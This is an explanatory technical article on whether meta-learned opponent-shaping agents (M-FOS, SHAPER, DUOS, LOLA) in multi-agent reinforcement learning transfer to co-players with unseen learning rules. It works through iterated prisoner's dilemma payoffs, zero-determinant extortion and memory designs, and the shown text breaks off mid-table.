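# Generalisation of Meta-Learned Opponent Shapers to Unseen Learning Rules

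## How shapers are trained, and what makes a learner unseen

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies several agents learning by trial and error in the same environment. Most learning agents treat the others as a fixed part of that environment. A shaper takes into account that the others are learning too, and chooses its behaviour partly to influence what they learn. In most of the games below both sides can gain, so "co-player" is more accurate than "opponent".

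A meta-learned shaper trains by playing a long series of matches against an agent that learns after each one. It then starts again with a fresh agent, often millions of times, while an optimiser adjusts the shaper towards behaviour that earned more reward. The shaper practises only against particular learners. A co-player it meets later may use a different learning algorithm, learn faster or have a different network, and it is not obvious that the shaper can influence what that co-player learns.

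### The games

The usual test bed is the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In any single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but two players who both defect get a third of what two cooperators get. Repetition changes the incentives because a player can respond to the other's last move. The best-known strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

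*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these payoffs to test a shaper called DUOS. Older papers mostly use −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for its victim. With the older payoffs, defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does, while with the newer ones it gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. No rescaling turns one set of payoffs into the other, so scores from the two sets of papers cannot be converted.

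The policy of a player who remembers only the previous round consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible joint moves in the previous round. With policies this small, researchers can calculate expected payoffs exactly instead of estimating them from play. Lee and colleagues weight each round 0.96 times as much as the one before, then rescale the sum so that values are in points per round.

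Four other games recur. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wins a point if the two coins match and the other wins a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. In Chicken, two drivers get 3 each if both swerve and 0 each if both go straight and crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. Stag Hunt rewards coordination. Two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but if one hunts hare instead, that player gets a safer 3 and the other gets 0. The Coin Game moves the dilemma onto a small grid, where a player gets 1 for picking up any coin, and the other player loses 2 if the coin was their colour. If both players take coins regardless of colour, they average zero. Cooperating in this game takes a sequence of moves rather than a single choice, and the policies are neural networks.

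### A known learner: the naive learner and LOLA

The simplest co-player is the naive learner. After each match it shifts its policy a little in the direction that would most have raised its own payoff, as though the other agent were going to play the same way again. Write $\phi_k$ for the numbers that fix its policy in match $k$, $\theta_k$ for those that fix the other agent's policy, and $V^{co}$ for the co-player's expected payoff. Then

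$$\phi_{k+1} = \phi_k + \alpha\,\nabla_{\phi} V^{co}(\theta_k,\phi)\Big|_{\phi=\phi_k}$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\phi$ gives the direction of steepest improvement and $\alpha$, the step size, sets how far the learner moves.

A shaper influences its co-player's learning through $\theta_k$, which appears in the gradient. Against tit-for-tat, a co-player that always cooperates earns 3 per round, and one that always defects earns 1.16 (a single 5, then a long run of 1s, discounted). Against an agent that always defects, the same two policies earn 0 and 1. The same learning rule therefore tends to move a co-player towards cooperation with tit-for-tat and towards defection with the agent that always defects. Two naive learners with random starting policies give each other no reason to cooperate, and *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that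 they learn to defect with high probability.

Their own method, LOLA, was by their account the first in multi-agent reinforcement learning to aim at shaping another agent's learning. A LOLA agent maximises the payoff it expects after the co-player has taken its next naive step, $V^{sh}(\theta, \phi + \Delta\phi)$, with $\Delta\phi = \alpha\nabla_\phi V^{co}$. A first-order approximation gives the update

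$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \delta\,\nabla_\theta V^{sh} + \delta\alpha\,(\nabla_\phi V^{sh})^{T}\,\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi V^{co}$$

where $\delta$ is the agent's own step size. The first term is ordinary naive learning. In the second, $\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi V^{co}$ measures how a change in the agent's policy would bend the co-player's next learning step, and $\nabla_\phi V^{sh}$ measures what a move by the co-player is worth to the agent. Their product is the profit from bending.

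To compute it, the agent needs the co-player's payoffs, parameters and step size, and the derivation assumes that the co-player learns by a naive gradient step. Foerster and colleagues relaxed one requirement with a variant that estimates the parameters from observed actions, but this variant still assumes the naive gradient step. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this assumption first among LOLA's limits, along with noisy higher-order derivatives and a horizon that covers only the immediate effect on the co-player.

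An early result suggests that shaping can still work when the shaper's assumption about how its opponent learns is wrong. In a round-robin tournament on the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA earned the highest average payoff in a field that included Q-learners, which estimate the value of each action and don't take the gradient step that LOLA assumes. However, LOLA was derived by hand rather than meta-learned.

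### The meta-game

Meta-learning replaces the derivation with experience. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treated a whole match as one move in a larger game, the meta-game, and trained a shaper called M-FOS to play it. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified the design into a shaper called SHAPER. In outline, training runs like this:

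1. The training program draws a co-player from the training population, a distribution over learners, and gives it a starting policy.
2. The two agents play a match, one episode of the underlying game, during which the co-player's policy does not change.
3. The co-player applies its learning rule, the procedure that turns the match just played into a new policy.
4. The shaper settles how it will play the next match. M-FOS outputs a new policy, SHAPER carries its memory forward, and an earlier method called the Good Shepherd keeps the policy it has.
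5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the end of the lifetime, which in the matrix games is often 50 or 100 matches.
6. The program adds up the shaper's payoffs over the lifetime, adjusts the shaper's parameters to raise that total, and starts again with a new draw.

Each lifetime covers the co-player's entire course of learning but counts as a single trial for the shaper, so the shaper can learn to accept a loss in the third match in return for a gain in the fortieth. LOLA cannot account for such a delayed gain because it looks only one step ahead in the co-player's learning.

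Let $\omega$ stand for the shaper's parameters, $\rho$ for the training population and $L_c$ for the learning rule of co-player $c$. Meta-training then looks for the $\omega$ that maximises

$$J(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} V^{sh}(\theta_k,\phi_k)\right], \qquad \phi_{k+1} = L_c(\phi_k,\theta_k)$$

where $K$ is the number of matches in a lifetime, the shaper produces each $\theta_k$, and the expectation also covers random starting policies and chance events in play. Papers vary the details. Lee and colleagues, for example, weight the matches so that the payoff of the first policy in a 100-match lifetime counts about sixteen times as much as that of the last, which favours a shaper that gets results early.

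How much $\rho$ contains also varies. Lu and colleagues use one fixed function for the co-player's update and take the expectation only over starting policies. Their shaper can therefore meet any number of new co-players, but they all learn in the same way.

### What "model-free" promises

The optimiser in step 6 needs only the total payoff, and no other information about the co-player. Lu and colleagues used genetic algorithms, which try many variants and create new ones from the best, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Neither differentiates through $L_c$, so the learning rule can be any code that the training program can run. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes this as black-box access, in contrast to the differentiable model of the opponent that LOLA and related methods need.

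That widens the range of learners researchers can train against, but it concerns only the optimiser's inputs and doesn't establish which learners the finished shaper can handle. $J$ averages over $\rho$, so training neither rewards nor punishes how the shaper would treat a learner that $\rho$ never produces. The shaper has no equation for the co-player, but its parameters still encode much of that co-player's behaviour. When Lee and colleagues retrained M-FOS for the prisoner's dilemma, they ran 1,024 updates of 4,096 lifetimes each, about 4.2 million lifetimes, against naive learners with a single step size.

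In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the strategy M-FOS learned depended closely on its training partner. Trained against a naive learner, M-FOS opened with tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switched back and forth between a mildly extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner oscillated behind it, never catching up because it takes only one step per match. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player that sees the shaper's next policy in advance and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS could no longer exploit a lag, and instead learned something close to a steady extortion strategy. Each shaper played only the learner it had trained against, so these runs don't show which strategy would work on a third kind of learner. The Cooperative AI Foundation's article leaves the shaping of a more diverse set of co-players, including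 humans, to future work.

### Ways of being unseen

A held-out learner is a co-player outside a particular shaper's training population, so the same learner can be held out for one shaper but not for another. Lee and colleagues' tournament included such a case. They trained DUOS against naive learners with a step size of 3, later drawn from the range 1 to 10, and then entered a naive learner with a step size of 25. This learner was faster than any DUOS had faced in training, but M-FOS had trained on exactly that step size for the prisoner's dilemma.

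Two papers that both report a step size of 1 may also be describing learners with very different speeds, because step size depends on how payoff is measured. The tournament learner's step size is 1 when its payoff is measured as a discounted sum and 25 when measured per round, since the two scales differ by a factor of $1/(1-0.96)$.

A new starting policy is the mildest kind of novelty. Nearly every evaluation includes new starting policies, because each lifetime begins with a fresh random draw. A good result on fresh draws from the same distribution shows only that the shaper has not memorised particular opening positions. Starts from outside the distribution can make a learner behave very differently. Lee and colleagues draw the starting log-odds of cooperation from a standard normal distribution, which puts about 95% of starting probabilities between 12% and 88%. A naive learner that began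 as a near-certain defector, with log-odds of −8, would have a gradient about 750 times smaller than one at even odds, other things equal, so its policy would hardly change even though it followed the familiar rule.

Changing the co-player's learning algorithm changes the direction of its learning as well as the pace. The co-player may estimate action values, look ahead, fit its policy to sampled play instead of exact payoffs, or be a shaper itself. Most people mean this kind of novelty when they ask whether shaping generalises, and it covers very different learners.

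A learner's architecture can matter even though the shaper encounters only its behaviour. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*. They gave one neural network two sets of weights that produced the same policy, applied a single LOLA update to each, and got very different policies. In a second test, they re-encoded the five-number policy so that one parameter affected all five states. The new encoding could express every policy the old one could, but LOLA stopped learning tit-for-tat.

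Their result concerns LOLA, but it arises from taking gradients in parameter space, which naive learners also do. Suppose a co-player stores its policy as $\psi$, with $\phi = Q\psi$ for some invertible matrix $Q$. One naive step on $\psi$ then moves $\phi$ by $\alpha QQ^{T}\nabla_\phi V^{co}$ instead of $\alpha\nabla_\phi V^{co}$. Two co-players can therefore behave identically before an update, follow nominally the same learning rule, and behave differently afterwards. Whether this makes a meta-learned shaper less effective is an empirical question.

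The last kind of novelty is a new format, meaning a different number of rounds per match or matches per lifetime. Lee and colleagues encountered this while reproducing SHAPER, whose published prisoner's dilemma results use lifetimes of 100 matches with 100 rounds each. In their own format of 50 matches with 20 rounds, a model trained on the long format earned 2.67 per round instead of 3.63. Models retrained on the short format averaged 2.97, so retraining recovered just under a third of the loss. The rest may be due to the short lifetime itself, in which the early matches, before the co-player has changed much, carry more weight, or the retraining may have fallen short. Raising this question requires a comparison with a matched shaper, meaning one trained under the test conditions.

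These differences rarely occur alone. A co-player that uses PPO instead of exact gradients usually also has a neural network and a different effective step size, so if a shaper fails against it, we can't tell from that failure which change was responsible.

### What can happen when they meet

A shaper steers a learner if the shaper's behaviour changes what the learner comes to do. Whether this happened is the most basic question about an encounter, and it cannot be judged from payoffs alone. In the Coin Game, DUOS got higher payoffs than a naive learner even though training had left it with a rule almost identical to an ordinary policy-gradient update. Lee and colleagues interpret this rule as not shaping anybody.

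For the prisoner's dilemma they ran a more telling control. They replayed the 50-match lifetimes that DUOS had played against a naive learner, with the same starting policies, but had DUOS use its final policy from the first match. By the last match the learner was cooperating in 14.1% of rounds, against 92.9% in the original lifetimes. The final policy could not have produced that cooperation without the sequence of policies leading up to it. The control does not test whether some other fixed policy might have done as well as that sequence, and the Good Shepherd searches for fixed policies that shape.

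Steering can lead to mutual cooperation, where each player gets close to 3 points per round, the most they can earn jointly. It can also lead to exploitation, which takes two forms. One is extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. It makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while the extortioner takes the larger share of the gains. Suppose the shaper holds its own gain over mutual defection at three times the co-player's. If the co-player cooperates in every round, the shaper gets about 3.73 points per round and the co-player about 1.91. The co-player does worse than under mutual cooperation but better than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, so it has a reason to cooperate.

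The harsher form depends on the co-player learning slowly, whereas extortion depends on this less, or not at all. A player that always defects can never average a payoff below 1, yet Lu and colleagues' naive learner scored below the equivalent value on their payoff scale because M-FOS kept changing policy faster than the learner could respond.

Shaping may also just fail. The failure is harmless if the co-player does not respond and the shaper earns roughly what a naive learner would have earned in its place. Checking this requires the naive learner's score against the same co-player as a baseline. The harm also depends on the game. Two agents that fail to influence each other drop to 1 point each in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken they crash. Lu and colleagues set the penalty for a crash at 100 points, and two LOLA agents, each trying to force the other to swerve, lost about 86 points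 on average.

Finally, the shaper can do worse than its co-player. In the same version of Chicken, LOLA tends to go straight after its first update. M-FOS, which had to start from a random policy, gave way and lost about as much as LOLA gained. M-FOS had trained against LOLA for this match-up, so unfamiliarity did not cause the loss. The result reversed once Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its opening policy as well. The gap between the two scores is not a reliable measure of which outcome has occurred. In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper that beats its co-player by 2.10 to 1.30 still earns less than it would have if both had cooperated.

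## Why a shaping strategy may or may not carry over to another learner

A shaper can profit from a learner in two ways. It can make cooperation the learner's most profitable policy and wait for the learner to find it, or it can keep changing its own policy so that the learner's policy always suits an earlier match rather than the current one. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, distinguish fixed policies that carry threats from "dynamical exploitation" of the learning process, and note that "opponent shaping" usually means the latter. The difference matters for transfer because an incentive should work on any learner that gets better at earning payoff, whereas a scheme that relies on a learner's mistakes needs the next learner to make the same ones.

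### Extortion as an incentive

Extortion is the clearest example of an incentive. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can impose a linear relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called such strategies "zero-determinant", after a determinant in their proof. The result also has a shorter proof.

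Write $v_{CC}, v_{CD}, v_{DC}, v_{DD}$ for the share of rounds that end in each joint move, with the shaper's move first, and $p_{CC}$ and so on for the shaper's probability of cooperating in the round after. Over a long match the shaper cooperates in a share $v_{CC}+v_{CD}$ of the rounds. That share must also equal $p_{CC}v_{CC}+p_{CD}v_{CD}+p_{DC}v_{DC}+p_{DD}v_{DD}$, because every round except the first follows one of the four joint moves. Subtracting one expression from the other gives

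$$(p_{CC}-1)\,v_{CC}+(p_{CD}-1)\,v_{CD}+p_{DC}\,v_{DC}+p_{DD}\,v_{DD}=0$$

The co-player can change the shares, but it can't break this equation, and the shaper alone chooses the four coefficients. Suppose the shaper wants its own payoff minus 1 to equal three times the co-player's payoff minus 1. With the 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs, the quantity (shaper's payoff − 1) − 3 × (co-player's payoff − 1) is −4 after mutual cooperation, −13 when only the shaper cooperates, 7 when only the co-player cooperates and 0 after mutual defection. The shaper makes its coefficients proportional to these four numbers:

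$$p_{CC}=1-4\lambda,\quad p_{CD}=1-13\lambda,\quad p_{DC}=7\lambda,\quad p_{DD}=0$$

The equation then becomes $\lambda\,[(s_{sh}-1)-3(s_{co}-1)]=0$, where $s_{sh}$ and $s_{co}$ are the average payoffs. This is the shaper's target relation. Any $\lambda$ above 0 and up to 1/13 gives valid probabilities. The midpoint, 1/26, gives Press and Dyson's example, in which the shaper cooperates with probability 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 respectively.

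If the co-player cooperates in every round, the shaper switches from cooperating to defecting with probability $4\lambda$ and back with probability $7\lambda$, so it cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The shaper earns $(7\times3+4\times5)/11\approx3.73$ and the co-player earns $7\times3/11\approx1.91$. If the co-player always defects, the shaper soon does too, and both get 1. Raising the factor to 5 gives the shaper 3.94 and the co-player 1.59 when the co-player always cooperates. As the factor grows without limit, the shaper's payoff approaches 4.33 and the co-player's approaches 1, which is what the co-player gets by always defecting, so it loses its reason to cooperate.

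The derivation doesn't depend on how the co-player learns, or whether it learns at all, but it does assume a long match. At the midpoint strategy, the two sides of the relation can differ by up to 26 points divided by the number of rounds, which is 0.26 for 100 rounds and 1.3 for 20.

### Which learners give in

A learner may not reach full cooperation even if full cooperation pays best. If it improves in small steps, it could stop at a policy that beats all its neighbours but is not the best policy. Press and Dyson tested this numerically with an extortion factor of 5. Their co-player climbed its payoff gradient under ten different weightings of the gradient's components. The extortioner reached its maximum every time, though they had no proof that every such path succeeds. The weightings represent how easily a learner can change its behaviour in each situation, which is roughly what the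 matrix $Q$ represented when it re-encoded a policy in the previous section.

Chen and Zinger (2014), in *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, studied a co-player that faces a fixed extortioner. The co-player changes its policy smoothly, its payoff rises throughout, and it does not stop while a small change could still improve that payoff. They proved that every such path ends with the co-player cooperating in effect all the time. Their proof works out how the co-player's payoff responds to each of its four probabilities of cooperating. Apart from a few degenerate cases, raising any of the four never lowers the payoff, and until the co-player cooperates fully, raising at least one of them increases it.

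The theorem covers a large class of learning rules, but under several assumptions:

- The shaper plays one fixed zero-determinant strategy that ties the two payoffs together positively, as extortion does.
- Both players remember only the previous round, and payoffs are long-run averages.
- A lone defector and its victim together earn more than two defectors and less than two cooperators. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 satisfy this, since 5 lies between 2 and 6.
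- The co-player pursues only its own payoff and doesn't slow to a standstill on the way.

*Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2021) extends the result to payoffs that give later rounds less weight. The 0.96 weighting that Lee and colleagues use satisfies the paper's conditions. With such payoffs, an exact extortioner has to defect in the first round, but the payoffs against a fully cooperating co-player are still 3.73 and 1.91. The paper also replaces the smooth path with a sequence of separate policies, each earning more than the last. These policies can differ by any amount, so a path can end only where no other policy would earn more. The paper's result about slopes is more informative for a learner that takes small steps. It matches Chen and Zinger's except in the first round, where cooperating more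 can sometimes lower the co-player's payoff until its other probabilities of cooperating have risen.

An extortioner's strategy can carry over to learners with unfamiliar step sizes. One example is a naive learner that maximises its long-run average payoff and has one parameter for each of the four joint moves, the log-odds that it cooperates next. Against an extortioner, every component of this learner's gradient is zero or positive, so a step of any size raises its cooperation or leaves it unchanged. A learner 25 times faster therefore reaches cooperation sooner and cannot overshoot. This guarantee does not hold for a network that shares parameters between situations and takes large steps, because a change that raises cooperation in one situation can lower it in another.

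None of this limits how long a co-player may take to learn to cooperate. The near-certain defector from the previous section would still hardly move in 50 matches, and Chen and Zinger's last assumption excludes learners whose progress dies away. A higher extortion factor slows learning further. By Press and Dyson's formula, a co-player that always defects would initially gain 3 points per unit of extra cooperation against tit-for-tat, but only about 1.15 against an extortioner with factor 3. A shaper that maximises its total payoff over a short lifetime may therefore do better with a smaller factor.

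The other assumptions matter too. Mirani and McAvoy (2021) showed this with simulated gradient learners in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*. They changed the payoffs to 5, 4, 3 and 0, so that two defectors earned more in total than a defector and a cooperator. Against each of 100 zero-determinant strategies, some of the learner's starting policies then led to mutual defection, about 15% on average.

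Mirani and McAvoy's second result is more worrying for trained shapers, because it uses the ordinary 5, 3, 1, 0 payoffs and drops only the requirement that the strategy be exactly zero-determinant. In one of their examples, the fixed player almost always cooperates after mutual cooperation and almost never cooperates otherwise. A learner could earn 2.57 by cooperating, but from about 61% of starting policies it ended up defecting and earning 1.06, which left the fixed player with 0.99 instead of 3.29. The learner stayed at defection because becoming slightly more cooperative mostly got it exploited. They picked this example as an especially bad one, and most of the 1,000 strategies they sampled had no such trap. Still, a neural network that has learned something like extortion is not guaranteed to lead every payoff-seeking learner to cooperate.

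A co-player that wants more payoff may still refuse to give in to extortion. Press and Dyson point out that if it believes the extortioner might change strategy, it can hold out for a better split. This turns the game into an ultimatum game, where one side proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off. Another shaper could hold out in the same way. Two extortioners with factor 3 would each need three times the other's gain above 1, which is possible only if both earn exactly 1. The outcome with people is less clear-cut, although in the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* they came to cooperate about as often with extortionate computer players as with generous ones.

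### Gains from a learner's mistakes

Once its naive learner had become cooperative, M-FOS alternated between mild extortion and defection, and scored higher than it could have through incentives. On Lu and colleagues' payoff scale, where mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2, M-FOS averaged −0.51. The learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than mutual defection.

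Extortion cannot push a co-player below the mutual-defection payoff. If it did, the extorting player would fall below that payoff by a multiple of the same amount, and their total would be lower than under mutual defection, which already gives the lowest total in this game. The learner's −2.14 must therefore come from its mistakes, which lowered its score by at least 0.14 per round compared with always defecting. The players' payoffs differ only when one defects and the other cooperates, and then by 3 points. Given the gap between their average scores, M-FOS must have defected on a cooperating learner in at least 54% of rounds.

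M-FOS exploits its opponent's lag, since each of the opponent's learning steps responds to a policy that M-FOS has already dropped. Cooijmans and colleagues describe M-FOS as using "arbitrarily fast policy changes" to derail learners. Press and Dyson, by contrast, argued that an extortioner that varies its strategy should do so slowly, because it can judge the co-player's behaviour only by averaging over many rounds, and if both sides changed quickly, each would be trying to outpace the other. M-FOS could succeed with fast changes because it had trained against an opponent whose learning speed never varied.

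Matching pennies isolates the gain a shaper makes by steering a learner from one exploitable policy to the next. The game is zero-sum, so the shaper has nothing to offer in return for compliance, and a learner that played heads with probability one half would lose nothing on average. M-FOS still won 0.20 points per round from a naive learner, compared with 0.02 for LOLA.

Lu and colleagues thought the learner's score below −2 suggested that M-FOS was profiting from incomplete learning. To test this, they removed the lag by using the look-ahead best responder, the co-player that adjusts to the shaper's next policy in advance. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, well above the payoff for mutual cooperation. They also plotted the payoffs that different co-player policies would earn against M-FOS's final policy, and the points fell close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, which is the signature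 of extortion. If the best responder cooperated in every round, −0.71 for M-FOS implies about −1.58 for the responder. Measured from −2, M-FOS then gained about three times as much as its co-player, the same factor as in the derivation above.

By this comparison, M-FOS gained about 0.20 points per round from the naive learner's lag. The figure is rough because the naive learner also needs time to become cooperative, whereas the best responder does not. Meta-training favours the strategy that earns those points whenever they are available, even if that strategy is useless against a learner without the lag. Extortion is safer to carry over to an unknown payoff-seeking learner, but meta-training gave M-FOS no incentive to adopt it until its training partner stopped making mistakes.

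The optimiser also influenced which strategy M-FOS found. Lu and colleagues' headline results take the better of two training methods for each pairing, and their appendix reports the two separately. With PPO, M-FOS scored −0.51 against the naive learner's −2.14. With a genetic algorithm it scored about −0.75 against −1.69, which leaves the naive learner above the mutual-defection payoff. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm instead produced the exploitative shaper (−0.73 against −2.09), while PPO produced one that roughly split the gains of cooperation (−1.03 against −1.02). The same architecture trained against the same learner can therefore find strategies whose gains come from different sources, and there is no reason to expect them to transfer equally well.

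### One schedule and three step sizes

A scheme that depends on lag can fail when only the learner's speed changes, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a learner cooperates with the same probability in every round of a match. The log-odds of cooperation start at −2, a probability of 0.12. They rise by 0.2 times the learner's step size after a match in which the shaper rewards cooperation, and fall by the same amount after one in which the shaper exploits it. They are limited to between −3 and 3, which keeps the probability between 0.05 and 0.95.

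Suppose also that the shaper trained against learners with a step size of 5 and settled on a fixed schedule of four rewarding matches followed by two exploiting ones. Each match then moves the log-odds of cooperation by 1. After the four rewarding matches the log-odds are 2, so the learner cooperates with probability 0.88 in the first exploiting match. That match lowers the log-odds to 1, so the learner cooperates with probability 0.73 in the second, and the shaper profits from both.

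With a step size of 1, four rewarding matches raise the log-odds of cooperation only to −1.2. The shaper therefore starts exploiting a learner that still mostly defects, cooperating with probability 0.23 in the first exploiting match and 0.20 in the second. If the schedule repeats, the slow learner gradually becomes more cooperative, because the four rewarding matches outweigh the two exploiting ones. However, its probability of cooperating when exploited does not reach 0.83 until the eighth repetition, near the end of a 50-match lifetime.

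With a step size of 25, the learner's log-odds of cooperating reach their upper limit of 3 after a single rewarding match, so the shaper's next three rewarding matches have no effect. The learner cooperates with probability 0.95 in the first exploiting match, but that match lowers the log-odds to −2, and the probability falls to 0.12 in the second. Repeating the sequence doesn't help, because the same thing happens each time.

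A rule that contains no step size could replace the schedule. Under this rule, the shaper watches the opening rounds of each match, which we assume give an accurate estimate of how often the learner cooperates. If the learner is cooperating at least 70% of the time, the shaper exploits it for the rest of the match. Otherwise, the shaper rewards cooperation.

| Learner's step size | Cooperation met by the fixed schedule's first two exploiting matches | Rewarding matches before the rule first exploits | Cooperation met by the rule when it exploits |
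|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23, 0.20 | 15 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.88, 0.73 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.95, 0.12 | 1 | 0.95 |

After its first exploiting match, the rule alternates between one rewarding and one exploiting match at all three speeds. In 50 matches, it exploits the slow learner 18 times, the medium one 24 times and the fast one 25 times. The rule still benefits from lag, but it starts exploiting once each learner has become cooperative rather than after a fixed number of matches. Trained shapers may or may not learn a similar rule, so the fast naive learner that Lee and colleagues held out from DUOS's training is an informative test.

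The rule requires up-to-date information about the co-player. If the shaper had to rely on the previous match, it would exploit the fast learner twice in a row, when cooperation was 0.95 and then 0.12, as the fixed schedule did. The rule also requires a learner that responds one match late. Timing its switches would not help the shaper exploit a co-player like the look-ahead best responder, which has access to the shaper's policy before each match, though extortion would still work.

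## Choosing what the shaper observes and remembers

The rule in the last example worked for all three learning speeds because the shaper could see how cooperative its co-player currently was, so it did not need to know how fast the co-player was learning. Some decisions do depend on learning speed, such as whether to exploit twice in a row. A single match is not enough to determine that speed, because it shows only the co-player's current policy, which a slow learner and a fast one can both reach. A shaper facing an unknown learner therefore has to infer the learning rule from how the co-player's behaviour changes between matches.

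How long this takes depends on the learner. The invented learner from the previous section starts with log-odds of −2, so it cooperates about 2.4 times in a 20-round match. After one rewarding match, the average rises to 2.8 if its step size is 1, to 5.4 if it is 5 and to 19 if it is 25. Chance typically moves the count by about 1.5 either way. One update is therefore enough to spot the learner with step size 25, but the one with step size 1 still looks like an agent that doesn't learn. It takes five rewarding matches for its average to reach 5.4. The shaper also has to keep track of its own play, because the same learner would have become less cooperative after a match in which the shaper exploited it.

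### Memory within a match and across matches

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory, which they call history and context. History covers the rounds played so far in the current match. It lets a player retaliate against a defection, as tit-for-tat does, and over a long match it may be enough to estimate the co-player's current policy. Context covers the earlier matches of the lifetime. A shaper needs it to compare one version of the co-player with the next, unless it receives that information as an input.

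### Four designs

In the simplest design, the shaper remembers only the last round. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, trained a shaper whose policy in the matrix games is the usual five probabilities of cooperating, fixed for the whole lifetime. The co-player takes 50 gradient steps in each training lifetime. One version of the training differentiates through all of the co-player's learning. The other uses evolution strategies, which try many randomly perturbed copies of the policy and move it towards those that earned more.

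Balaguer and colleagues write that they make no assumptions about the co-player's learning rule. This is true of the optimiser in the second version, but all their simulated learners used gradient ascent. The finished policy can't respond to how fast a co-player learns, so, as with a fixed extortioner, whether it transfers to other learning rules depends on the incentives it creates.

M-FOS has no recurrent memory in the matrix games either. A feed-forward network takes the two policies from the last match, its own and the co-player's, and outputs its next policy. Lu and colleagues argue that this is sufficient because every co-player they tested updates from the current policies alone. This holds when the learning rule is the same in every lifetime. If the rule varies, co-players with step sizes of 1 and 25 can have the same policy, and M-FOS has to respond to both the same way.

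Remembering one more policy would solve this for a naive learner. A shaper that also knew the co-player's payoffs could calculate the step size from any component $j$ of the policy whose gradient is not zero:

$$\alpha=\frac{(\phi_{k+1}-\phi_k)_j}{\big(\nabla_\phi V^{co}(\theta_k,\phi_k)\big)_j}$$

Other learners keep information that isn't in their policy. A learner with momentum, for example, partly repeats its earlier steps, so its next policy depends on more than the current pair of policies.

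For the Coin Game, where the co-player's policy is a neural network, Lu and colleagues used two recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers called a hidden state from one step to the next. One network plays the game and resets its hidden state after each match. The other processes the previous match and outputs a vector that influences how the first network plays the next match.

SHAPER combines these roles in a single recurrent network. The network reads each round as it happens and keeps its hidden state until the lifetime ends, so the same state serves as both kinds of memory. In the matrix games, SHAPER has 1,104 parameters, compared with 5,360 for Khan and colleagues' version of M-FOS. They gave this version access to all past matches to make the comparison fair, so their results test SHAPER's simpler architecture more than the value of memory.

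A co-player often learns from many games played in parallel, while each copy of the shaper sees only one of them. Khan and colleagues addressed this by averaging the shaper's hidden states across the parallel games. This made M-FOS train faster in the prisoner's dilemma but made no significant difference elsewhere. They suggest that SHAPER already gets enough information from its longer memory.

DUOS separates the agent that plays from the rule that changes it. A small inner network plays each match, responding only to the previous round. A second network, the meta-network, then changes the inner network's log-odds of cooperating in each of the five situations that its policy distinguishes. Meta-training fixes the meta-network's weights, which stay frozen at deployment. For each situation, it reads:

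- which situation it is, and what share of the last match's rounds the players spent in it
- how often the co-player cooperated in it, smoothed as $(n_C+1)/(n+2)$ for $n_C$ cooperations in $n$ rounds
- the inner network's own probability of cooperating and its average reward there

The meta-network also receives the match's average reward and DUOS's own payoff matrix, but never the co-player's policy, payoffs or learning rule. Its recurrent memory and the inner network both persist for the whole lifetime, so DUOS accumulates experience in both. Lee and colleagues limit each requested change to less than 1 in log-odds, so moving from a 95% chance of cooperating to 5% takes about six matches, while M-FOS can make the same switch in one.

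| Design | What it reads | Memory within a match | Memory across matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | The last joint move | One round | None |
| M-FOS, matrix games | Both players' policies from the last match | One round | The last pair of policies |
| M-FOS, Coin Game | The grid, both players' last rewards and the last match's play | Recurrent, reset after each match | The last match |
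| SHAPER | Its own view of each round | Recurrent | The same recurrent state, kept for the lifetime |
| DUOS | A summary of the last match, its own policy and its own payoffs | One round | A recurrent state and the inner network, both kept for the lifetime |

### What memory earned against familiar learners

Khan and colleagues compared three of these designs in gridworld games. Besides the Coin Game, they used versions of the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies on an 8×8 grid, where each player sees only part of the board. Players collect two types of coin, one for each move in the matrix game. When one player hits another with a beam, both receive a payoff from the matrix game. The mix of coins each player holds determines its probability of making each move.

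The co-players were naive learners of the same kind as in meta-training, with new starting weights. These average scores per match therefore measure the value of memory against a familiar learning rule, with the row agent's score first and its co-player's second:

| Agent | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid | Matching pennies on a grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 | 0.14, −0.14 |
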